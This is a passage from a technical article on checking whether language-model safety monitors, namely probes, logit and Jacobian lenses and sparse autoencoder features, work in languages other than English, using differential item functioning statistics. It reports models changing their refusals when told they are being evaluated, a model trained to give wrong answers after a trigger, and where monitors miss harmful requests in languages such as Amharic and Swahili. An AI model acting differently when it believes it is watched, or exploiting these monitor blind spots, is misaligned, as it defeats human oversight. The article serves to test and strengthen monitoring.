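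As a control, Nyoma compared two GPT-2 models. One learned to give right answers normally and wrong ones after a trigger, while the other learned only the wrong answers and so had no right answers to conceal. Residual rank, a measure of how widely activations spread beyond their eight main directions, was more than twice as high in the first model. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model from the language test, residual rank was also higher for honest mistakes than for correct answers. Asking that model questions in a weaker language is likely to produce more honest mistakes.

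### A high-stakes probe in Indonesian

Testing probes for high-stakes conversations doesn't require knowing what the model believes, because people can judge the stakes from the text. Wiryadi (2026) translated McKenzie and colleagues' test sets into Indonesian and scored them without retraining the probes. The mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. These losses are much smaller than the 6% to 13% performance gap between the synthetic conversations used for training and more natural ones. Wiryadi considers that gap the more pressing concern for deployment.

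This result is encouraging for Indonesian, but Indonesian is a well-resourced language written in the Latin alphabet, so the result may not extend to languages like Amharic. The harmfulness probes that failed in Amharic also did well in French and Vietnamese. The AUROC of 0.896 also doesn't show that the English threshold works in Indonesian.

### Probes for harmful plans and awareness of being tested

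There appear to be no published tests of whether probes for harmful planning, or for a model's awareness that it is being tested, work across languages. Without such tests, we can't assume that a probe built for English works in Hindi or Swahili.

The closest evidence on awareness of being tested comes from behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told four models in English and five Indian languages that a conversation was a formal safety evaluation. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 10.6 percentage points in English and by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 1.1 points in English and 4.5 in the Indian languages. The models responded to the announcement in every language, but this doesn't show that they represented it along the same direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*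 (2026) found that a linear probe could separate test contexts from others at some layers of every model it examined, but Noël's results show how much such a direction depends on wording even in English.

*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) included an Urdu test in which language was confounded with what the test was meant to measure. The evaluation prompts had formal Urdu headers and instructions to reason step by step, while the ordinary prompts had casual English headers and instructions to give only the answer, so a probe trained on this contrast could be detecting Urdu rather than evaluation.

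Two of the notes Garg and colleagues used would make a better starting point. Both tell the model that its responses are logged, but one says the purpose is to improve the product and the other says an AI safety team will review them. Neither mentions a test, and both exist in all six languages. The refusal rate for harmful requests was 4.6 points higher with the safety-team note. A tester could train a probe on the two English notes and score it on the Hindi ones, using several rewordings of each note to check that the probe hasn't just learned to detect the phrase "safety team".

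Anyone testing planning probes would have to record which language the model reasons in. If a user writes in Telugu and the model plans in English before replying, a probe on the planning tokens is being tested on English, and a good score would be little evidence that it works on plans written in Telugu.

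## Testing lenses and learned features in other languages

A tester with no labelled examples of harmful plans could use a lens to look for alarming words partway through the model's computation. On a Telugu prompt, those words may well come out in English. The model might work partly in English, or the lens might just be biased towards English words. Which explanation is right affects whether an English list of alarming words would work on Telugu prompts.

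### How a lens turns an activation into words

To choose its next token, a model multiplies its final activation by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, the simplest kind, applies the same step to an activation from an earlier layer:

$$p = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr),$$

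where norm rescales the activation as the model does before its last step.

Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens, with rows (2, 0) for "steal", (1, 1) for "password" and (0, 1) for "bread". If we ignore the rescaling, an activation of (2, 1) gives them scores of 4, 3 and 1, and probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. The lens lists "steal" first, whether or not the model later writes it.

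Training doesn't make a model keep its intermediate activations readable in this way, so the logit lens can produce nonsense in early layers. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers. Other lenses first convert the activation into the form the last layer uses. The tuned lens does this with a matrix and an offset for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction.

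The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces $h_\ell$ in the formula with $J_\ell h_\ell$, where

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

This matrix records how a small change to the activation at one token affects the final activation at that token and every later one, averaged over a thousand prompts. The readout therefore lists words that the activation tends to make the model produce, at that token or later.

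The tuned lens is poorly suited to finding content that the model leaves out of its reply, because it is trained to match the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the steps before it. If a model is about to open a Swahili reply with a polite phrase, the tuned lens may show that phrase when the tester is looking for "steal".

### Where the English-pivot claim comes from

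Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. One of their tasks was to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese, where the right answer is 花. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the readout was close to uniform for the first 40. It favoured English words such as "flower" in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese only in the last ten.

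Wendler and colleagues found that much of Llama-2's activation pointed in directions that had little effect on the next token, which the logit lens can't read. They interpret the model as working with concepts that belong to no particular language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that it translates into English, thinks, and translates back.

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Multilinguality* that Llama-2, when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, answered "Toronto" in Chinese, although the logit lens had shown the correct answer, "Ottawa", in English a few layers earlier. An English word that appears in the middle layers while a model processes a non-English prompt can therefore be informative even when it never reaches the output.

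Gurnee and colleagues both read the activations and changed them. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small", and the Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English before the model answered 大 ("big"). They then swapped the activation's components along the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the model answered 长 ("long") instead. So the directions that the lens labels with English words affect the Chinese answer.

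### English thinking or an English readout?

The swap shows that the direction matters, but its English label may come from the lens. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese question about the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens gave "London" and the Chinese-fitted lens gave the Chinese equivalent, 伦敦. Only the lens differed, so the difference in output can't show which language the model was using internally.

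Such disagreement was common on Ministral-3-8B, where the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%. He and colleagues also split each token's score into contributions from features that many tokens share. When the two lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both about 60% of the time on Ministral and 44% of the time on Qwen3.5-9B. In these cases, the lenses may well be detecting the same concept but producing words for it in different languages.

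This can't explain Wendler and colleagues' result, because the logit lens isn't fitted to a corpus. But the logit lens may be biased toward English for another reason. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared the logit lens with the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model on the same activations. The mixture model learns where each language's activations usually lie, then estimates which language a new activation resembles. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English considerably more weight than the other two methods did.

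I don't think we can treat either alternative as neutral. The tuned lens learns to match the model's output, so it should favour the output language. The mixture model learns from activations labelled by input language, so it may favour the language of the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which method is right without a ground truth. The logit lens results also varied by model, with English competing more strongly with the target language in Llama-2 than in the more multilingual Aya-23 or Apertus.

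Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, provide evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. They found sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the last token's activation from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good run was translating into English, copying at layer 16 of 34 switched the output to English, even when the activation came from an unrelated sentence. The sentence's content began to transfer only at layer 17, and a particular non-English target language only at around layer 24. The order was the same in two other models.

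The push towards English comes before the content and doesn't depend on it. This fits better with concepts that languages largely share, plus a separate default towards English, than with a model that composes an English answer and then translates it. But the tasks were translation and reading comprehension, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with harmful requests.

An English watch-list may therefore work on Telugu prompts in a model trained mostly on English but less well in a more multilingual one. Changing the lens could also change the result. Even if no English word appears, the concept could still be there under a different name.

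### Words that can't appear in the list

A lens scores individual tokens, so a word that the tokenizer splits has no score of its own. Suppose a tokenizer has a single token for "explosives" but splits the Amharic equivalent, ፈንጂዎች, into five tokens, one for each character. Qwen's tokenizer averages about five tokens per Amharic word. Suppose also that a monitor raises a flag whenever a word from its watch-list appears among the lens's top ten tokens. If a tester translates the watch-list into Amharic, the entry ፈንጂዎች can never match, however strongly the model represents explosives.

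Adding the first fragment, ፈ, to the watch-list wouldn't help much, because it also begins the Amharic words for "horse" (ፈረስ) and "exam" (ፈተና), and the monitor would flag harmless text about both. Longer fragments can also mislead. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, a model answered a Chinese question about Antarctica with "South America". The two names start with the same token in Chinese, so anyone scoring only that token would have marked the wrong answer correct.

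Splitting also complicates the English-pivot debate. If "explosives" is a token and ፈንጂዎች isn't, the English word can top the list because the Amharic word isn't on it. All the Chinese words that Wendler and colleagues chose were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. When the model only had to repeat a word, the English word's probability rose before the correct word's in the other languages, but in Chinese the two rose equally early. They suggest that tokenization may be the reason.

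Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) offer a partial remedy called Concept Lens in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. It starts with the fragments an ordinary lens shows, such as "black" for a black hole. The model completes these into candidate phrases using the prompt as context, and each phrase is scored against the original activation. On 2,400 test prompts across five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten 36.6% of the time when one lens supplied the fragments and 54.5% when another did.

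Most of the failures occurred because the right phrase was never among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it by hand, it reached the top ten at least 80% of the time. A watch-list could supply candidates in the same way, so the monitor would score ፈንጂዎች as a whole word. In another test, they split words such as "airport" into two tokens, and the method matched at least 98% of them to the original word. But a model probably represents "airport" much better than an Amharic word split into five tokens, so this needs testing in Amharic.

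### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into parts without using a word list. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each activation as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

with nearly all the strengths $a_i$ equal to zero. The dictionary may hold 16,000 directions or more, of which perhaps a hundred are active at once. Researchers call each direction a feature and usually name it by reading the texts that activate it most. If those texts are in English, a name such as "refusal" is only a guess about what the feature does in Japanese.

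The rebuilt activation is never exact, and the missing part can matter. Qian and Scherrer reproduced the switch to English by adding a single direction to the activation, but no set of features they tried had the same effect. A monitor that uses only features could miss a signal that a simple probe would detect.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for safety features in three models and eight languages, including English, German, Arabic and Hindi. For each language and layer, they picked the five features that best predicted harmful responses and the five that best predicted harmless ones. These signals were strongest in late layers, but the languages had the most in common in the middle layers. English had the least in common with the others. A monitor that uses English features from a late layer would therefore get a strong signal, but one that is less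 likely to carry over to other languages.

A different sample of prompts might produce a different list of five. As with cosines between directions, a low overlap between the English and Hindi lists means little until we know how much the lists from two halves of the English prompts overlap.

### A refusal feature that changed sign

A small experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B used 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a collection of jailbreak tests, which GPT-4o-mini translated into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. Gemma generated 30 tokens in reply to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as a refusal or not. A logistic regression then predicted refusal from one feature at a time.

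For feature 14018, the coefficient was +0.98 in English and −0.79 in Japanese. Raising the feature's activation by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of refusal by about 2.7 in English and by 0.45 in Japanese. If this is right, the feature fails even configural invariance, because its slope changes sign between the two languages. Many other features that predicted refusal in English also stopped predicting it or had coefficients that changed sign.

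One of several reasons to doubt this is that the experimenter selected features that were statistically significant in English. Suppose 2,000 of the dictionary's 16,000 features were active often enough to test, and none had anything to do with refusal. About 100 would still pass a one-sided test at p < 0.05 by chance. In the other languages, most of these would stop predicting refusal and about half would have a negative coefficient, which is much like the reported pattern.

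The reversal in Japanese has a one-sided p-value of 0.999, so chance alone would produce a result this extreme in the wrong direction only about 1 time in 1,000. But testing 100 features in three languages means running 300 tests, and if they were independent, at least one would come out this extreme by chance about 26% of the time.

Labeling errors could also have caused the reversal. A reader of the write-up suggested that Japanese refusals often begin with a polite preamble, so cutting the reply at 30 tokens might remove the refusal. If the feature is most active when Gemma refuses politely and at length, those replies would be labeled as compliance and the coefficient would turn negative. GPT-4o-mini may also have missed refusals, as the automated judge in the joint government exercise often did in Japanese. Nobody checked the translations either.

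A better test would choose the features using half of the English prompts, then measure them on the other half and on the Japanese prompts, with complete replies and native speakers' labels. If the English coefficient fell from 0.98 to 0.3 on the second half, 0.3 would be the right figure to compare with the Japanese coefficient. The tester would also need to settle which layer to read, because the write-up places feature 14018 in layer 12 in one passage and in the final layer in another.

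### Checks for a lens

The matched prompts and harmless twins described earlier can also be used to test lenses. The tester applies the same lens to the prompts in every language, then repeats the test with a lens fitted on the target language. If the two lenses disagree far more often than two lenses fitted on the same language do, the result depends on the text used to fit the lens.

Native speakers should write the watch-list for each language, including synonyms and common inflections, and the tester should run each entry through the tokenizer to find the ones that can't match. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages, which is a sensible model for a watch-list. Lists for languages that use another script should also include words in Latin letters, because *The Latin Substrate* found romanized fragments in the late layers. Testers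 should use the English list for every language. Other languages can also appear on English prompts. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results in English, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fraud" along with a Chinese character for "fake".

A matching token doesn't always identify a language. Japanese and Chinese share so many characters that *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) classifies tokens only as English or non-English. This ambiguity matters little if the monitor is meant to detect a concept, provided the shared character means the same thing in both languages.

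A known-answer test uses prompts whose hidden concept the tester already knows. Gurnee and colleagues asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the lens showed "spider" although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. A tester can translate a few hundred such questions, keep the ones the model answers correctly in both languages, and count how often the lens shows a word for the concept in any language.

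Tests on a model trained to have a known behaviour are closer to safety monitoring. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used AUROC to measure how well such a model's behaviour could be predicted from the total probability the Jacobian lens gave to various word lists. The researchers took their layers from earlier work, so they couldn't pick the ones that gave the best score. The same test could be run in Amharic with an Amharic word list.

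A baseline on harmless text measures how often alarming words appear in the readout for no good reason. Longer prompts give these words more opportunities to appear. If the chance is 0.2% at each token in every language, a harmless English prompt with 20 tokens has a 4% chance of at least one false match, while an Amharic version with 100 tokens has an 18% chance. The gap widens for AI agents, which process much longer texts. *BabelArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents, found that they used substantially more tokens in low-resource languages than in English on one set of matched tasks.

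The last two checks together show how much a match is worth. Suppose the known-answer test finds the concept 80% of the time in English and 35% of the time in Amharic, and that alarming concepts behave like the ordinary ones in the test:

| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Lens shows the concept when it is present | 80% | 35% |
| Lens shows an alarming word on harmless text | 4% | 18% |
| A match multiplies the odds that the concept is present by | 20 | 1.9 |
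| No match multiplies the odds by | 0.21 | 0.79 |

When a readout shows no alarming words, the odds of a hidden alarming concept fall by about four-fifths in English but only about one-fifth in Amharic. An operator therefore learns very little from a clean readout in Amharic.

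## Finding the kinds of prompt on which a probe behaves differently

A probe's true-positive rate averages over many kinds of request, so it can be high even when the probe does badly on one kind. Suppose a test set has ten categories of harm with 100 prompts each, and a probe catches 90 prompts in every category in English. In Swahili, it catches 94 in nine of the categories but only 54 of the requests for help with theft. Its true-positive rate is 90% in both languages, but it misses 46 theft requests in Swahili and only 10 in English.

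Comparing only the theft prompts isn't enough either, because those in one language may be more serious than those in the other. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes impact, any difference in results between groups, from differential item functioning (DIF), a difference that remains between comparable members of those groups. An exam question has DIF if boys and girls of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. Here, a category has DIF if the monitor is more likely to flag its English requests than equally severe Swahili ones, or the reverse.

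### Comparing prompts of equal severity

The standard method comes from *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986). The tester sorts prompts into bands of similar severity, compares the languages within each band, and combines the results into one number. Suppose native speakers have rated 300 theft requests in each language, 100 per band. A mild request might be about taking a colleague's lunch, a moderate one about shoplifting clothes, and a severe one about robbing an occupied house.

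| Severity | English prompts flagged | Swahili prompts flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2.25 |
| Moderate | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 2.25 |
| Severe | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 2.25 |

The odds of a flag are the number of flagged prompts divided by the number of unflagged ones. For mild prompts, the odds are 20/80 = 0.25 in English and 10/90 = 0.11 in Swahili, a ratio of 2.25. To combine the bands, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged English prompts in band $k$, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers for Swahili, and $N_k$ the total. The common odds ratio is

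$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k} = \frac{9 + 18 + 9}{4 + 8 + 4} = 2.25.$$

Without the bands, a different mix of prompts could hide this. If the Swahili set had 60 mild, 70 moderate and 170 severe prompts, the monitor would flag 6 + 28 + 136 = 170 of them, the same number as in English.

### How large a difference is

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that develops exams, converts the odds ratio to a scale it calls delta:

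$$-2.35 \ln(2.25) = -1.9.$$

The minus sign means that the monitor is less likely to flag the Swahili prompts. ETS then sorts differences into three classes, which *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* also gives in log-odds:

- **Class A, negligible:** the difference is smaller than 1 delta unit or not significantly different from zero.
- **Class B, slight to moderate:** the difference is too large for class A but doesn't qualify for class C.
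- **Class C, moderate to large:** the difference is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

A difference of 1.9 is large enough for class C, but the class also depends on the number of prompts. If we treat the prompts as independent, the standard error is about 0.48, and the difference just passes the significance test. The same flag rates would put theft in class B with 50 prompts per band in each language, and in class A with 20. A tester with a small sample could therefore call a serious gap negligible.

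Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for class C often has low detection rates even with large samples. In the theft example, if the true difference were 1.9, a fresh sample of 100 prompts per band would reach class C only about 60% of the time. A tester should therefore report the estimate and its confidence interval, here −2.9 to −1.0, along with the letter.

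Testing 18 categories in nine languages at the 5% level would also produce about eight false alarms by chance, even if there were no DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing company ACT, notes that when a DIF test flags only about 5% of exam items, a sizeable share of those flags could be mistakes.

### When the gap changes with severity

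The odds ratio was the same in every band of the theft example, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF, the gap changes with severity and may reverse, and the Mantel-Haenszel method can miss it. If the monitor instead flagged 35 mild, 60 moderate and 75 severe Swahili prompts, the common odds ratio would be exactly 1, because the extra flags on mild prompts would cancel the missing flags on severe ones. But the monitor would miss 25 severe prompts in Swahili and only 10 in English.

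Rogers and Swaminathan (1993), in *A Comparison of Logistic Regression and Mantel-Haenszel Procedures*, note that the Mantel-Haenszel method was never designed for this case, and compare it with a more general one. Logistic regression models the chance $p$ of a flag as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 S + b_2 G + b_3 SG,$$

where $S$ is severity (0, 1 or 2) and $G$ is 0 for English and 1 for Swahili. In the terms of Zumbo (2001), in *Investigating DIF by Statistical Modeling Of The Probability Of Endorsing An Item*, DIF is uniform if severity and language don't interact, so that $b_3 = 0$, and non-uniform if they do. A non-zero $b_2$ is like a change in intercept, and a non-zero $b_3$ is like a change in slope.

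The tester fits the model with severity alone, adds language, then adds the interaction, and checks whether each addition improves the fit more than chance would. In the original theft example, the full model gives $b_1 = 1.79$, $b_2 = -0.81$ and $b_3 = 0$. Each step up in severity multiplies the odds of a flag by six in both languages, and switching to Swahili divides them by 2.25. With the 35, 60 and 75 flags instead, severity has about half as much effect on the log-odds in Swahili as in English, so $b_3$ is clearly negative.

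Logistic regression also suits monitors with more than two outcomes, such as passing a request, sending it to a second model or blocking it. *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)* (Zumbo, 1999) uses one regression framework for both yes-or-no and ordered outcomes. If the tester has the probe's raw scores, a linear regression on the same terms uses more of the information and can reveal a shift that hasn't pushed many prompts across the threshold.

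### What to match on

These results are only as reliable as the severity ratings. Human ratings have the advantage of not depending on the model or the probe, but raters in different countries may apply different standards, as they may with harm labels. Some bilingual raters should therefore rate a shared set of prompts in both languages to reveal any difference in how people use the scale.

If every Swahili prompt is a translation, the tester could match each one to its English version instead. Each pair then forms its own band, and the common odds ratio is the number of pairs in which the monitor flags only the English prompt divided by the number in which it flags only the Swahili one. Suppose the monitor flags both prompts in 35 of the 100 moderate pairs, only the English one in 25, only the Swahili one in 5, and neither in 35. The flag rates are still 60% and 40%, but the odds ratio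 is now 25/5 = 5 instead of 2.25. Finer matching generally raises the odds ratio, so the ETS cut-offs don't mean the same thing for pairs as for broad bands.

Matching prompts on the probe's English score causes a different problem. Suppose English and Swahili scores have the same average and spread, with a correlation of 0.8. Prompts that score two standard deviations above average in English will average only 1.6 above it in Swahili, because their high English scores are partly due to noise. The probe will then seem 20% less sensitive in Swahili. If the tester matches on the Swahili score instead, the probe will seem 20% less sensitive in English. The tester can detect this error by running the comparison in both directions. Matching on the English score also assumes that score is correct, so a probe that underrates theft in English but rates it properly in Swahili will appear faulty in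 Swahili.

A third option is to match prompts on their average score across several other probes, much as psychologists match students on their total exam score. Like factor analysis, this would miss a bias that all the probes share.

The probe's own score can't be the matching variable. Two prompts with the same score fall on the same side of the threshold, so the monitor flags both or neither. If we matched on the score, no category could show differential item functioning (DIF) in its flags.

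### Choosing anchors

A tester without severity ratings needs anchors, which are categories or prompts assumed to behave alike in all languages apart from any general shift. Suppose the average score is 1.5 points lower in Swahili for eight categories and 2.5 points lower for theft. With the eight categories as anchors, theft shows a DIF of −1. With theft as the anchor, the other eight each show a DIF of +1. Both results come from the same scores, and neither includes the 1.5-point drop shared by all nine categories.

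Purification is the usual way to choose anchors. The tester starts with all the items, removes those that show DIF, and repeats the analysis until the list stops changing. Zwick's review found that purifying the matching score this way helps when most DIF runs in one direction but can reduce detection when it is balanced. Zwick recommends it when the likely pattern is unknown. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, also caution that purification doesn't always make the results more accurate. It seems a reasonable default for a low-resource language, where most errors probably lower a probe's scores. But if most categories have shifted in the same way, the procedure may keep the shifted ones as anchors and remove the few that haven't shifted.

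### The largest study so far looks at refusals

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of this kind for safety probes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it studied whether models respond safely to harmful prompts. It treated models as test takers and prompts as exam questions, and counted a safe response as a correct answer.

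The study used the 315 prompts of MultiJail in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. It tested sixteen models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. On a sample of 300, its safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

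Zhang and colleagues analysed the grades with item response theory, which estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They modelled the chance that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\bigr).$$

- $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language.
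- $\beta_i$ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is how much harder the language makes every prompt.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, which is its DIF.
- $\alpha_i$ is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones.

The average $\alpha$ was 2.72. On a prompt with that $\alpha$, a model whose safety exceeds the prompt's difficulty by 1 has a 94% chance of responding safely. A $\tau$ of 0.58 lowers that chance to 76%.

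The equation can't separate these effects without further assumptions. Adding 1 to $\gamma_L$ and subtracting 1 from every $\tau_{iL}$ leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding 1 to both $\gamma_L$ and every $\delta_{jL}$. The responses alone therefore can't show whether Swahili makes prompts harder or makes models less able. Zhang and colleagues used anchors to fix the scale and assumed that most values of $\tau$ are close to zero.

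The researchers' first attempts to choose anchors failed. Purification left no anchors, because a prompt that was suitable in one language was often unsuitable in another. The Mantel-Haenszel method gave no result for about a third of prompt-language combinations, and the ETS scheme put nearly everything in class C. They instead excluded prompts that almost every model passed or failed, then chose as anchors the 40 whose estimated parameters differed least from English on average, as measured by Lord's chi-square.

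These anchors are better than the other candidates but imperfect. In a logistic regression check, the anchors showed non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates. In simulations where half the prompts had DIF, only 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty when the DIF ran in balanced directions, but 60% were faulty when it all ran in one direction, which is worse than choosing at random.

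### What they found about languages and prompts

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Configurations of the same model aren't independent evidence, but when Zhang and colleagues kept one per model, English was still the least safe language for six of the 16 models. English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on a second dataset, XSafety.

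Removing responses that showed Grok hadn't understood the prompt changed its unsafe rates by less than one percentage point in each of the four languages checked, so failure to understand the prompts doesn't explain its better results outside English. This is another reason not to treat English scores as the correct ones.

Language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variance in the prompt-specific gap $\tau$, so most of the variation was specific to individual prompts. A test by category could therefore miss prompts on which the probe behaves very differently, and a tester who finds a category with DIF should then examine its prompts one by one.

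In the study's category results, theft had the highest average $\tau$ among the 100 largest gaps, at 4.02 across 18 combinations of prompt and language. Zhang and colleagues suggest that physical harms may carry over between languages less well than abstract ones. But much of the high average for theft comes from one prompt. At least seven of the 18 combinations are translations of a question about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. Without those seven, the theft average falls to about 2.1, close to the figure for discrimination.

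Automatic scores of translation quality had a correlation of about −0.10 with $\tau$, so they explained only about 1% of its variance. This probably understates the importance of translation quality. The scores had average correlations of only 0.09 in Chinese, 0.24 in Thai and 0.29 in Bengali with native speakers' ratings, and a noisy measure weakens any correlation. Native speakers' ratings correlated even less with $\tau$ (−0.01), but they rated only 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. A fault this rare can explain very little of the overall variance and still cause many of the worst cases.

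Several mistranslated prompts support this reading. The Bengali version of the hot-wiring prompt asks how to warm a car. Another Bengali prompt replaces illegal drugs with medicine, and a Chinese one asks how to secretly drink someone's drink instead of how to drug it. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme gaps, when two would be expected by chance.

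Some prompts had large gaps even when the translation was perfect. Native speakers reviewed 30 of these prompts and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as one requesting someone's US Social Security number. It is hard to know whether 12 is high without the same count for prompts with small gaps. Grading may also have contributed to the gaps, because three AI judges disagreed on 17.7% of responses to the 100 prompts with the largest gaps, compared with 9.8% of responses to the other prompts.

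A tester could apply the same equation to probes by replacing "responds safely" with "flags the prompt" and treating probes on different models as the test takers. This would need dozens of models. With only one probe, matching by severity is the practical choice.

### Do questions keep their properties in translation?

In the equation, each prompt has the same discrimination $\alpha_i$ in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) provide evidence against this assumption in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, though from exam questions rather than safety prompts. They gave 102 open models 250 maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 multiple-choice questions in seven languages, then fitted a separate item response model for each language.

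Questions that were hard in one language tended to be hard in others. On the maths problems, the rank correlation between two languages averaged 0.50 for difficulty but only 0.10 for discrimination. Estimation noise doesn't explain the difference. Within a language, discrimination estimates from two halves of the models had a correlation of 0.61, and correcting for that unreliability raises the 0.10 only to about 0.14. If safety prompts behave the same way, some of what Zhang and colleagues attribute to $\tau$ may be a change in discrimination. That possibility is a good reason to include the interaction term in the regression when testing a probe.

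Dhar and colleagues also object to using DIF here at all. The method compares groups of equal ability, but language itself affects how well a model performs, so it isn't clear what equal ability means. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Swahili. If we compare its Swahili answers with its own English answers, nearly every question will seem to have DIF. If we compare them with the answers of a model that scores 50% in English, the results won't show the general loss of ability in Swahili.

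The workaround was to use as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. Relative to these anchors, 48.3% of the other maths problems and 31.8% of the other multiple-choice questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. In Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. Many of these shifts could occur even when languages agreed on the overall order of difficulty. Science and medical questions kept their order of difficulty better than other subjects, yet science, technology, engineering and maths had the highest rate of differential item functioning (DIF), at 45%.

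The anchors make the test possible, but the objection still holds, because the test can't detect any loss that the anchors share with the other questions. Someone testing a probe can mostly avoid this problem by matching prompts on severity, which people can rate from the text alone.

### What to do with a flagged category

If theft falls in class C for Swahili, for example, the tester should first have native speakers review the theft prompts, mixed with prompts from categories that showed no DIF. The reviewers should again not see the probe's results.

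If the reviewers find that a prompt has lost its meaning in translation, as with the request to warm a car, the tester **repairs the translation**, scores the corrected prompt and repeats the analysis for the whole category. If that one prompt caused most of the gap, the gap should shrink sharply.

The tester should **relabel** a prompt if its wording is right but its label or severity rating is wrong. MultiJail is supposed to contain only harmful prompts, but one asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading. If a probe gave such a prompt a low score in Swahili and a high score in English, the English score would be the mistake. The tester should correct the label in every language and move the prompt to a different severity band if necessary.

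If the translations and labels are correct, the tester should retrain the probe. The new training data should include Swahili theft requests at all three levels of severity, along with harmless requests on the same subject, such as how to stop shoplifters. The tester then checks every category again on separate prompts, because changing the probe's direction changes all the scores. If only the theft scores have shifted, lowering the threshold for all Swahili prompts is a poor substitute for retraining, because it would add false alarms in the nine categories where the probe already worked.

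**Reporting a real difference** is appropriate if the gap remains after these steps, or if there are too few Swahili examples for retraining. The flag rates in each severity band are more useful to an operator than the odds ratio or the ETS class. In the theft example, the monitor misses 10 of every 100 severe requests in English and 20 in Swahili. An operator can use those numbers to decide whether a person should review Swahili requests about theft.

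## Setting thresholds and calibrating scores for each language

A probe that passes all these tests still needs a threshold, and its scores need calibrating if an operator will read them as probabilities. The threshold and the calibration both depend on the scale of the scores, which often differs between languages.

### Ranking transfers better than scale

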